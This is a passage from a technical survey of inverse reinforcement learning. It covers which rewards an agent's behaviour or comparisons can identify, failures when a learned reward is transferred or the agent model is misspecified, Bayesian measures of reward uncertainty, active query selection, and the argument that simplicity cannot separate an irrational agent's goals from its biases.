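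Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γ Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. It can be any function of the state, as in the earlier formula for the rewards that fit an optimal policy, but the loss from each suboptimal action must be positive instead of just non-negative. A constant reward now fits only an agent that takes every action in every state.

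The theorem also assumes that the way the agent chooses among equally good actions gives no extra information. An agent with two optimal actions could, in principle, encode its whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability that it chooses the first.

### Redistribution over next states

Skalse and colleagues consider two kinds of noisy agent, which both choose actions by applying the same exponential formula to action values. The soft-optimal agent takes its own future randomness into account when calculating these values, while the Boltzmann-rational agent calculates them as if it would act perfectly from the next step on. In both cases, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

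Redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states while keeping their average the same for each state and action. It did not appear in Cao and colleagues' theorem because their rewards depend only on the state and action. In the example below, yellow boxes hold cheese with probability 0.9 and blue ones with probability 0.2.

| Box | Reward for cheese, empty box (first mouse) | Reward for cheese, empty box (second mouse) | Average for both mice |
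|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1, 0 | 0, 9 | 0.9 |
| Blue | 1, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 0.2 |

The first mouse wants cheese, while the second wants empty boxes, especially yellow ones. Their action values are the same, so they choose yellow equally often, and we can't tell them apart however many choices we observe. If yellow boxes always held cheese, the reward for finding one empty could be any number, because it would never affect the average.

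In practice, an observer sees trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that an agent passes through, and has to work out the policy from them. For a noisy agent this makes little difference, since only the rewards of unreachable transitions become completely unconstrained. An optimal agent, however, may never enter most of a maze, and the observer then learns only that the rewards there don't make a detour worthwhile. A side room could contain a lot of cheese, for example, if entering it gave a shock painful enough to outweigh the cheese.

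### Comparisons between trajectories

Instead of watching behaviour, an observer can show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. The usual model assumes that the person makes more mistakes when the two are close. If their total discounted rewards are G₁ and G₂, the person prefers the second with probability

exp(G₂/λ) / [exp(G₁/λ) + exp(G₂/λ)]

Suppose the person can also compare fragments of trajectories. They can then compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. If they prefer the step with probability p, its reward is λ ln [p/(1 − p)]. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if the observer knows λ. They also rule out redistribution, because the person sees what was in the box.

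A person who never makes mistakes reveals less. If such a person ranks cheese above a crumb and a crumb above nothing, the crumb could be worth 10% as much as the cheese or 90%, so the observer doesn't know whether to take a crumb or open a box that holds cheese half the time. With λ = 1, a person who makes mistakes might prefer cheese to nothing 73.1% of the time and a crumb to nothing 62.2% of the time, which means the cheese is worth 1 and the crumb 0.5. As with a soft-optimal agent, the observer can infer the size of the gap from the frequency of mistakes.

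This advantage depends on comparing the same pair repeatedly and on the assumed relation between gaps and mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to the gap would add no such information.

How much error-free comparisons reveal depends on the environment. They never determine the reward's scale, but a tie can determine a ratio. If taking one action once is as good as taking another twice in a row, the first action's reward is 1 + γ times the second's. In other environments, the comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards and which are positive, negative or zero. As in Amin and Singh's experiments, the observer can learn more by choosing what to ask. Comparisons between gambles over trajectories reveal ratios even when they contain no errors.

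The table summarises the comparison for one fixed environment.

| Data | Changes to the reward that remain possible | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Any change to unreachable transitions, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Policy of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
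| Policy that takes all optimal actions | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least a change of scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the order and the zeros | Not always |

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone whenever each can rule out something the other can't. For example, exact totals for whole trajectories rule out redistribution but not all shaping, while exact action values rule out shaping but not redistribution.

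### Using the reward where the observer learned it

The ambiguity that behaviour leaves is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. If the agent is optimal, the observer can copy it. Data from a noisy agent reveal how all policies rank, as well as which is best. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A noisy agent's policy leaves only the first two undetermined, so every reward that fits it gives the correct ranking.

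An optimal agent's policy generally doesn't reveal this ranking of policies, just as the mouse's favourite food doesn't reveal the best substitute. The ranking matters because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum in practice, and engineers then need to know which of two imperfect policies is better.

### Using the reward somewhere else

If someone filled every yellow box with cheese, the two mice with opposite tastes would choose differently, because yellow would be worth 1 to the first mouse and 0 to the second. An observer who had picked the wrong reward would then predict the wrong choice.

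Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any target number for each state and action, there is a second reward that meets two conditions. It differs from the first only by redistribution in the old environment, and its average in the new environment equals the target wherever the probabilities have changed. For each state and action, the second reward must satisfy two equations, one that keeps the old average and one that sets the new average to the target. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions both add up to 1, so neither can be a multiple of the other.

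Suppose the chance of cheese in a yellow box falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and choose a target of −10. If x is the reward for cheese and y the reward for an empty box, the equations are

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9 and 0.8x + 0.2y = −10

The solution is x = 11.8 and y = −97.2. A robot trained on this reward would behave perfectly among the old boxes, but would avoid yellow boxes among the new ones, even though yellow boxes are still a much better choice.

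Smaller changes in the environment require more extreme rewards. If the chance fell only to 0.89, x would be 109.9 and y would be −980.1. An observer who knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 faces much less uncertainty, because the average reward for a yellow box at the new chance of 0.8 must be between 0.8 and about 0.91. This limits the size of the error, but the observer could still choose wrongly between options with similar average rewards.

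The theorem also requires rewards that can vary with the next state, because redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action. Transfer can still fail in that case because of potential shaping, as when someone swapped the rooms at the ends of the mouse's tunnels, but the observer then has one unknown per state instead of complete freedom for every changed action. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action may also be wrong. A mouse that cares about cheese gets an average reward of 0.9 from yellow boxes at the old odds and 0.8 at the new ones, so an observer who treats 0.9 as a fixed reward for choosing yellow will be wrong once the odds change.

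It is safer to treat finding cheese and finding nothing as separate states if the observer has good reason to believe the mouse doesn't care which colour of box it opened. Both colours then share the same two rewards. The gap of 0.7 between yellow and blue implies that cheese is worth 1 more than an empty box, which is enough to predict the mouse's choices at any odds.

A change in the discount factor causes similar trouble. Shaping with γ = 0.9 adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. At γ = 0.89, this addition equals harmless shaping plus 0.01Φ(s′), so a potential of 1,000 in one state becomes a bonus of 10 for every visit to it. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the dynamics, however small, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well rank policies in almost exactly opposite ways. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on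 the next state.

### Agents that do not discount exponentially

All these results assume that a delay of t steps multiplies a reward by γᵗ. Psychologists and economists often find that hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + kt) instead, describes people and animals better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After buying the membership, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

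It is no longer clear what optimal behaviour means for such a person. A resolute agent follows its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. The three always agree under exponential discounting, because it is the only form that never causes such reversals.

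Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of these agents in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. For the naïve and sophisticated agents, the policy determines the reward up to changes that shift all action values in a state by the same amount. These changes resemble potential shaping, but no simple formula gives the new rewards, which must be calculated backwards from the end of the run. For the resolute agent, whose choices can depend on the time as well as the state, Skalse and Abate leave the exact ambiguity as an open problem.

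The ambiguity matters if the observer wants to know what the person would do without the reversals. Suppose a hyperbolic mouse, again with k = 1, takes each of two tunnels half the time. The left tunnel may give 1 now and the right one 2 at the next step, which the mouse discounts to 1, or both tunnels may be empty. An exponential planner with γ = 0.9 should go right in the first case, because it values the delayed 2 at 1.8, but be indifferent in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure is possible for every reward, in any such environment where the agent has some control over its next state, unless the agent's discount for a one-step delay equals the planner's γ.

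### When the model of the agent is wrong

An observer who assumed nothing about how an agent plans would learn even less, but any simple assumption about how people plan will be partly false. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aimed to identify exactly which false assumptions are harmless, and Skalse and Abate later extended its results.

An observer who assumes that the agent takes every optimal action and no others will infer the wrong set of best actions if the agent ever does otherwise. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent can tolerate more error, and will still find the optimal policy if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To recover the ranking of all policies, this observer must be right about everything except the temperature, since an error in the temperature only rescales the inferred reward. The soft-optimal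 model also gives the right ranking if only its temperature is wrong.

Confusing the two noisy models can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a mouse's left tunnel contains a crumb worth 1 and leads to a room with five doors, four of which give a shock of −10. The right tunnel has no crumb and leads to a room with five harmless doors. What happens after the mouse goes through a door is the same for every door. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational mouse goes left 73% of the time, because it expects to choose the safe door. A soft-optimal mouse values a choice of five harmless doors at ln 5, or about 1.61, so it goes right 61% of the time. An observer who mistook it for a Boltzmann-rational mouse would conclude that the right tunnel has the higher reward.

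In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a nearly correct model at least gives a nearly correct reward. Ordinary distance is a poor way to compare rewards, because doubling a reward can move it far without changing how it ranks policies, and a tiny reward is close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate instead replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, scale both to length 1, and halve the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A small result also guarantees that optimising one reward loses little of the other, relative to the range that policies can achieve.

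By this measure, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, or an angle of at least 60 degrees between the rewards. The cause is the same as in transfer. If the agent uses γ = 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89, the observer regards shaping with 0.89 as harmless, but for the agent it isn't.

These are worst cases. If the observer in this example picked the agent's true value function, the error in each reward would be only 0.01 times the expected value of the next state. The error becomes large when the observer picks a value function far from the true one, and the agent's behaviour provides no evidence against such a choice.

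Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. At a temperature of 1, a mouse that values yellow boxes 0.01 more than blue ones chooses yellow 50.25% of the time, and a mouse with the opposite preference does so 49.75% of the time. Confusing their rewards gives the maximum distance of 1, though either mouse would lose very little reward from the mistake because the boxes differ in value by only 0.01. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not solve the problem, because adding the same large potential shaping to both rewards makes them large without changing either mouse's choices.

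Restricting the possible rewards can help more. If the observer knows that only a single transition has a nonzero reward, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, and the argument about the discount factor no longer applies. But the true reward has to satisfy the restriction. Even then, a Boltzmann model with the wrong dynamics recovers the exact ranking of policies only if, for every candidate reward, the error changes behaviour as a different temperature would. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behaviour sometimes caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

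## 2007 to 2025: measuring the uncertainty about the reward in bits

An observer usually finds some rewards more plausible than others, but a set of possible rewards doesn't record this. Each choice by a noisy agent also shifts the observer's beliefs a little without ruling out any reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) therefore inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The entropy of that distribution measures how uncertain the observer still is about the reward.

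The observer starts with a prior p(R) and needs to know how probable each action would be under each reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp[Q(s, a)/λ] / Σ_b exp[Q(s, b)/λ]

Here Q is the optimal action value under R, and λ is the temperature. If the data D consist of actions a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the observer's distribution after seeing the data:

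p(R | D) = p(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … / p(D)

Suppose a mouse has a temperature of 1, and the observer thinks it equally likely that yellow boxes are worth 1 more to it than blue ones or 1 less, so the observer's entropy is 1 bit. If the mouse opens a yellow box, the probability that it prefers yellow rises to 0.731 and the entropy falls to 0.84 bits. If it opens a second yellow box, the probability rises to 0.881 and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. If it then opens a blue box, the entropy goes back up to 0.84 bits. A surprising choice can make the observer less certain, although observations never increase entropy on average.

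Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing the prior to suit the task. For example, an observer with no idea of the reward could use a uniform prior. If most states probably have negligible rewards, the observer could use a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero. They prove that when the expert is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy, Ng and Russell's method picks the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The sparsity penalty in that method therefore acts as a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

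### Uncertainty between and within cells

The posterior has a simple relation to the cells of rewards that no data of a given kind can separate. All rewards in a cell make any observed behaviour equally probable, so when we compare two of them, the likelihoods cancel:

p(R₁ | D) / p(R₂ | D) = p(R₁) / p(R₂)

However much data the observer collects, the odds between the two rewards stay where the prior put them.

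Suppose a mouse with a temperature of 1 chooses between two tunnels, and the observer considers three rewards. Under the first, the mouse wants a crumb in the left tunnel. Under the second, it wants to reach the room behind that tunnel. The left tunnel is better by 1 under both, so these two rewards share a cell, and the observer gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 within it. Under the third, the right tunnel is better by 1. The observer thinks the mouse is equally likely to prefer left or right.

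| Observations | Wants the crumb | Wants the left room | Prefers right | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| One left turn | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.37 |
| Ten left turns, no right turns | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

The crumb stays four times as likely as the room throughout. After ten left turns the observer is almost certain of the cell. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and further left turns will not reduce it. An observer who began with the weights reversed would end with them reversed, so the two observers would never agree on what the mouse wants.

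To state this in general, let C be the cell that contains the true reward. The uncertainty about the reward is the uncertainty about the cell plus the average uncertainty within cells:

H(R) = H(C) + H(R | C) and H(R | D) = H(C | D) + H(R | C)

The last term is the same in both equations because behaviour does not change the proportions within a cell. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives I(R; D) = I(C; D), so everything behaviour reveals about the reward is information about its cell.

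*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the same result for partially identified models in statistics. Once we fix the part that data can identify, the data don't change the distribution of the rest. They can still change the observer's beliefs about the rest indirectly, if the prior links the two parts. In the example, the probability that the mouse wants the crumb rises from 0.4 to 0.8 only because the observer has learned that the mouse prefers the left tunnel.

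The prior's weights matter when someone has to act. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the average reward under the posterior, because a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so its expected value equals its value under the average reward. If someone swaps the rooms behind the tunnels, left is better by 1 for a mouse that wants the crumb, and right is better by 1 for a mouse that wants the room. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, left is better by 0.6 on average. The observer with reversed weights would go right, and no amount of data from the original maze could show which observer is mistaken.

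When rewards are real numbers, a low posterior entropy can be misleading. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward on states and actions has 100 numbers, and a noisy agent's policy identifies 80 of them. With enough data, four times as many observations roughly halve the error in each of these 80 numbers, which lowers the differential entropy by about 1 bit per number, or 80 bits in total. The entropy can keep falling without limit while the other 20 numbers stay as uncertain as the prior makes them, given the 80 that the observer has learned.

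### How many experiments a reward requires

Counting bits also gives a lower limit on the number of experiments an observer needs. The count below uses the setting of *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where an experimenter who fully controls the environment wants to find every state's reward to within ε, on the standard scale from 0 to 1. The count itself does not come from a published paper.

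Estimating one reward to within ε takes log(1/(2ε)) bits, because the estimate covers an interval of width 2ε. Estimating the rewards of n states therefore takes roughly n log(1/ε) bits. Each experiment reveals at most n log m bits, which is n bits when there are two actions. In that case, the experimenter needs at least about log(1/ε) experiments, however they choose them.

Amin and Singh's algorithm needs a number of experiments proportional to log(n/ε). With 20 states and an ε of 0.01, it takes 11. Even if the experimenter already knows which states are best and worst, the other 18 rewards require 18 × log 50, or about 102 bits. Each experiment yields at most 20 bits, so any algorithm needs at least six experiments.

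The algorithm's final six experiments are close to this limit, since each one tests all 18 rewards at once. The first five experiments, which find the best and worst states, are much less efficient. They could yield up to 100 bits, but they make only 28 comparisons between states, which yield at most 28 bits. Identifying the best and worst of 20 states takes only log(20 × 19), or 8.6 bits. This count doesn't rule out a design that finds these states faster, but it doesn't show how to construct one.

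### Choosing what to observe

Bits can also help an observer decide what to watch next. Let Y be the agent's still unknown response to a query q, such as a request to act from a particular state. The expected information gain of the query is the mutual information between the response and the reward, given the data so far:

EIG(q) = H(R | D) − H(R | D, Y) = H(Y | D) − H(Y | R, D)

The second form is usually easier to calculate, and subtracts the part of the response's unpredictability due to the agent's own randomness. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and MacKay in 1992. In its experiments on learning from comparisons, expected information gain did better overall than two alternatives, one of which was to ask the question with the least predictable answer.

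An observer may learn nothing about the reward from even the least predictable choice. If the observer already knows that two boxes are equally good, the mouse's choice between them has 1 bit of entropy, but all of it is noise, so the expected information gain is zero. If the yellow box may be better or worse than the other by 1, the choice still has 1 bit of entropy, but 0.84 bits are noise, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits. If the difference is 3 instead, the mouse makes fewer mistakes and the expected gain rises to 0.72 bits.

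A perfect optimiser with a single best action in each state adds no noise, so the observer should ask the question whose possible answers are most evenly balanced, as in a binary search. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) adapts this search to demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes. The method starts with a finite list of rewards and merges any that have the same optimal actions in every state, adding up their prior probabilities. The observer then asks about the state where the most popular action has the least support among the remaining candidates.

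Under conditions on the noise and on how the candidates differ, the chance of picking the wrong policy after t questions is provably at most N(1 − ρ)ᵗ. N is the number of candidate policies, and ρ is a constant below 1/4 that is larger when there is less noise and the questions separate the candidates better. With 1,000 candidates and ρ close to 1/4, 35 questions bring this chance below 5%. Twice as many candidates would require two or three more questions.

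Melo and Lopes warn that choosing questions actively gains almost nothing if every policy is possible. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies. If all are equally likely, the learner has n log m bits to learn and gets log m bits from the answer in each state. It must therefore ask about all n states, and the order makes no difference. To ask fewer questions, the learner needs a prior under which the right action in one state is evidence about the right action in others.

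In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues used expected information gain to choose questions for the designer of an AI agent. A designer who adjusts a reward until the agent behaves well reveals which behaviour is best in the training environment, but not how the alternatives rank. In one example, Alice penalises layovers and her agent books the right flight, so she never notices that the reward omits her dislike of overnight flights. The learner can discover this dislike by asking her to choose between two rewards, one that leads to a cheap overnight flight and one that leads to a more expensive daytime flight.

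In their main experiments, a simulated designer answered 20 questions, each with five options, and the learner had a list of a million possible true rewards. The learner's uncertainty over that list was at most 19.9 bits, and each answer provided at most 2.3, so identifying the reward would take at least nine questions. Questions that the learner chose for their expected information gain led to much better behaviour in new environments than random questions did. To save computation, the learner built each set of five options one option at a time, which worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets.

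### Asking for whole trajectories

It is easier for a driver to drive for a while than to label hundreds of separate moments. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) therefore let the observer choose a starting state and watch a whole trajectory from there. To estimate the expected information gain from a starting state, they drew 20 rewards from the posterior and simulated two trajectories under each. They divided each trajectory's probability under its own reward by its average probability under all 20, and averaged the logarithms of these ratios. This estimate cannot exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, even if the true gain is larger.

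One test of the method used a grid of 36 squares with a goal worth 100, three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties between 0 and 100, and a jail that the agent can never leave. Another used grids of 49 squares with a random reward in each square. In both tests, expected information gain left less uncertainty about the reward than the rival methods did, and it led to better policies.

A competing 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park starts each trajectory where the expert's actions along it are least predictable. On the grid with the jail, it chose the jail every time. All five actions have the same effect there, so the expert picks among them at random. Each choice has log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of entropy but gives no information about the reward.

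A whole trajectory gave more information than a single action, but less than the same number of actions requested one at a time in states the observer chose. Trajectories are therefore worth requesting if they take the demonstrator much less effort than answering the separate requests.

All these calculations rely on an accurate posterior, and sampling from one is slow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) approximates it with a neural network. On 100 random grids, the method's 90% ranges for the reward contained the true value in 90% of states, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method that was overconfident. When the observer could ask for up to 30 short trajectories, the overconfident method stopped improving after about 10, while the new one did almost as well as slow sampling. Choosing queries with the new method also worked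 better than choosing them at random in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing that is too large for the slower methods.

### Information that changes no decision

Trying to separate two rewards in the same cell adds nothing to a question's expected information gain, because no answer can separate them. Choosing questions by expected information gain may still lead the learner to ask ones that separate rewards for which it would act in the same way. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) calls this potentially wasteful and proposes learning only which class the reward belongs to, with classes chosen for what matters to the task, such as rewards that rank behaviours identically.

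Suppose an observer must open one box for the mouse in the kitchen and one in the cellar. In the kitchen, the mouse prefers yellow by either 1 or 3, with equal probability. In the cellar, it prefers one colour by 0.5, and either colour is equally likely. At a temperature of 1, watching one choice gives 0.072 bits of information about the reward in the kitchen and 0.044 in the cellar. The observer learns more about the reward by watching the kitchen, but only watching the cellar can improve their decisions, because they will open the yellow box in the kitchen whatever they see.

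Measuring information about the learner's total loss does not solve the problem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner with three actions. The learner knows that one action gives 0, but not which of the other two gives 50 and which gives −100. It takes the safe action and knows that its loss compared with the best action is exactly 50. Because the loss is certain, a query has no value by this measure, even though one good answer could gain the learner 50.

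Asking about the state with the largest possible loss can also be a poor choice. Suppose the learner makes a choice worth 2 or −2, followed by one worth 10 or −10, and doesn't know which action is better in either case. If γ is 0.9, the possible loss from the first state is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, compared with 10 from the second. With a 2018 method by Brown, Cui and Niekum, the learner would therefore ask about the first state. If the learner is equally likely to start in either state, its expected loss is 10.5. Learning the right action in the first state reduces this to 9.5, but learning it in the second reduces it to 1.

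Bajgar and colleagues instead consider each state separately and compare the learner's action there with every alternative. They classify the learner's action in each comparison as at least as good, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. The observer picks the query that gives the most information about these classes. In this example, the observer asks in the cellar, where the class is uncertain. Another observation in the kitchen has no value because yellow is the right choice there under both rewards.

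If every action loses less than the threshold ε(1 − γ), the discounted total loss is less than ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its total loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability comes from the observer's posterior, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the expert.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that the method always reaches this goal. As long as no policy meets the standard, there is a state where the learner's action loses at least ε(1 − γ) with probability at least δ/n. The expert would act differently there depending on whether the learner's action is best or clearly worse, so watching the expert provides some minimum amount of information. The entropy of all the classes together is finite, and dividing it by this minimum gives an upper limit on the expected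 number of queries.

That limit is far too high to be useful for planning. For a grid of 100 squares with 5 actions, a temperature of 1/4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the classes have at most 3,170 bits of entropy, but the guaranteed gain per query is only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, so the limit is about 9 trillion queries. Bajgar and colleagues stress that the theorem rules out getting stuck forever, which happened to the 2023 method in the jail, and they do not claim that the limit is tight.

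In practice the method needed far fewer queries. One version weights each loss by how often the learner visits the state. On 16 random grids of this size, where the agent always started in one of two squares, this version met the standard within 50 queries and had no actual loss. The unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did worse, as did maximising information about the reward, so the weighting seems to have made the difference. On grids of 64 squares where the agent could start anywhere, learning about the reward and learning about losses worked about equally well, because almost any state could matter.

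*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) uses a similar idea without a prior. The learner knows neither the reward nor the transition probabilities, so it has to explore the environment while it watches the expert. It keeps bounds on the error in its estimated reward, and explores where that error could most affect the value of its policy from the starting state. Errors in states that are hard to reach have little effect on that value, so the learner can leave them uncorrected.

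## 2016 to 2025: when the observer does not know the agent's beliefs or how it plans

A slightly wrong model of the agent can lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward. For people and animals, the observer often has no trustworthy model. People misjudge odds, give in to temptation and forget things, and nobody has a complete list of their errors. The observer therefore has to use the same behaviour to infer both the agent's reward and how it plans or what it believes about its environment.

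### Every reward fits some planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a pair (p, R). The reward R is what the agent wants. The planner p maps any reward to a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the environment and the agent's complete, deterministic policy π. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

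Any reward R is consistent with the agent's policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

Suppose a mouse knows that the cheese is in the yellow box, and opens that box instead of the blue one. It may like or dislike cheese, and its planner may be to go for what it likes, go for what it dislikes, always open yellow or always open blue. Of these eight combinations of taste and planner, four fit what the mouse did. It may like cheese and go for what it likes, dislike cheese and go for what it dislikes, or have either taste and always open yellow. If all eight combinations were equally likely at first, the observer has ruled out half of them and so gained 1 bit about the combination, but 0 bits about the taste, because each taste appears in two of the remaining four.

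The same is true with any number of states. Whatever the reward, one planner in every mⁿ returns the observed policy, so if all planners are equally likely, the policy is equally probable under every reward. To learn anything about the reward, the observer has to consider some planners more likely than others. If the observer assigns 70% probability to the planner that goes for what the mouse likes, and 10% to each of the others, the choice of yellow has probability 80% if the mouse likes cheese and 20% if it avoids it. The choice then gives 0.28 bits about the mouse's taste, but the observer can't tell from it whether 70% was right.

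Watching the agent in more environments does not solve this problem, although it let Amin and Singh recover the reward of a perfect optimiser. If the cheese moves to the blue box and the mouse follows it, the observer knows that the mouse doesn't always open the yellow box. But the mouse may still dislike cheese and seek what it dislikes, or go to the cheese out of habit, whether or not it likes it. All the environments can be treated as parts of one large environment, so the theorem still applies to the agent's policy across them.

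This ignorance can lead to large losses for an observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the observer follows, there is a possible reward for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward. This follows from considering the reward with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. Under that reward, any policy is either at least half the gap below the best or at least half the gap above the worst. In the latter case, the policy falls at least half the gap short of the best if the true reward is the negative of this one, because the worst policy is then the best.

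### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then build three pairs directly from the policy π:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
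| Follow π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others |

All three pairs in the table fit the behaviour, and all three are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits, (p, R). Running p on R gives π, so adding one short instruction to a program for (p, R) gives a program for π. A few more short instructions build any of the pairs in the table from π. The shortest program for each pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest program for (p, R), where c is small in any reasonable programming language.

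A similar step reverses the intended pair (p, R), the one people would judge a sensible account of the agent. Let −p be the planner that changes the sign of a reward before passing it to p. Given −R, it changes the sign back and returns p(R), which is π. The observer therefore cannot tell an agent that maximises R from one that minimises −R when p is perfectly rational. Any biases in p have matching ones in −p. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits.

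A few bits could still matter. If the sign changes took 10 bits, a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit would favour the intended pair by about 1,000 to 1. But differences this small depend on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair would be shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is clearly longer than the pairs in the table. The intended pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one pair takes information that the policy doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule that separates people's goals from their mistakes.

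These arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. A human policy is very complex, and the shortest program for it may work by running a flawed planner on a reward. In that case the intended pair would be among the simplest, and the details of the planner's biases would not add to its length, because any program for the policy would have to include them. Even then, the pairs in the table would be at most c bits longer, so the observer would rely on a small difference that depends on the choice of language.

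### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. An observer might assume that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, which makes a consistent minimiser very unlikely. An observer might also believe what people say about their goals. That is an assumption too, because a statement is also behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce it.

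Looking inside the agent may also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a poker hand that only one possible pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the winner the money. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect him to win because of his confidence. Her algorithm would show whether she judged her chances from her cards or from Bob's confidence, but only to someone who already knew what its variables stood for.

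Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let an observer infer the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is not enough on its own, because the person could be minimising the negated reward in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

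Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on grids of 196 squares. The demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, each with and without random noise. A neural network modelled how the demonstrator plans. To build in the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations. They judged each inferred reward by how much of the true reward an optimal planner earned when pursuing it.

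| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum true reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
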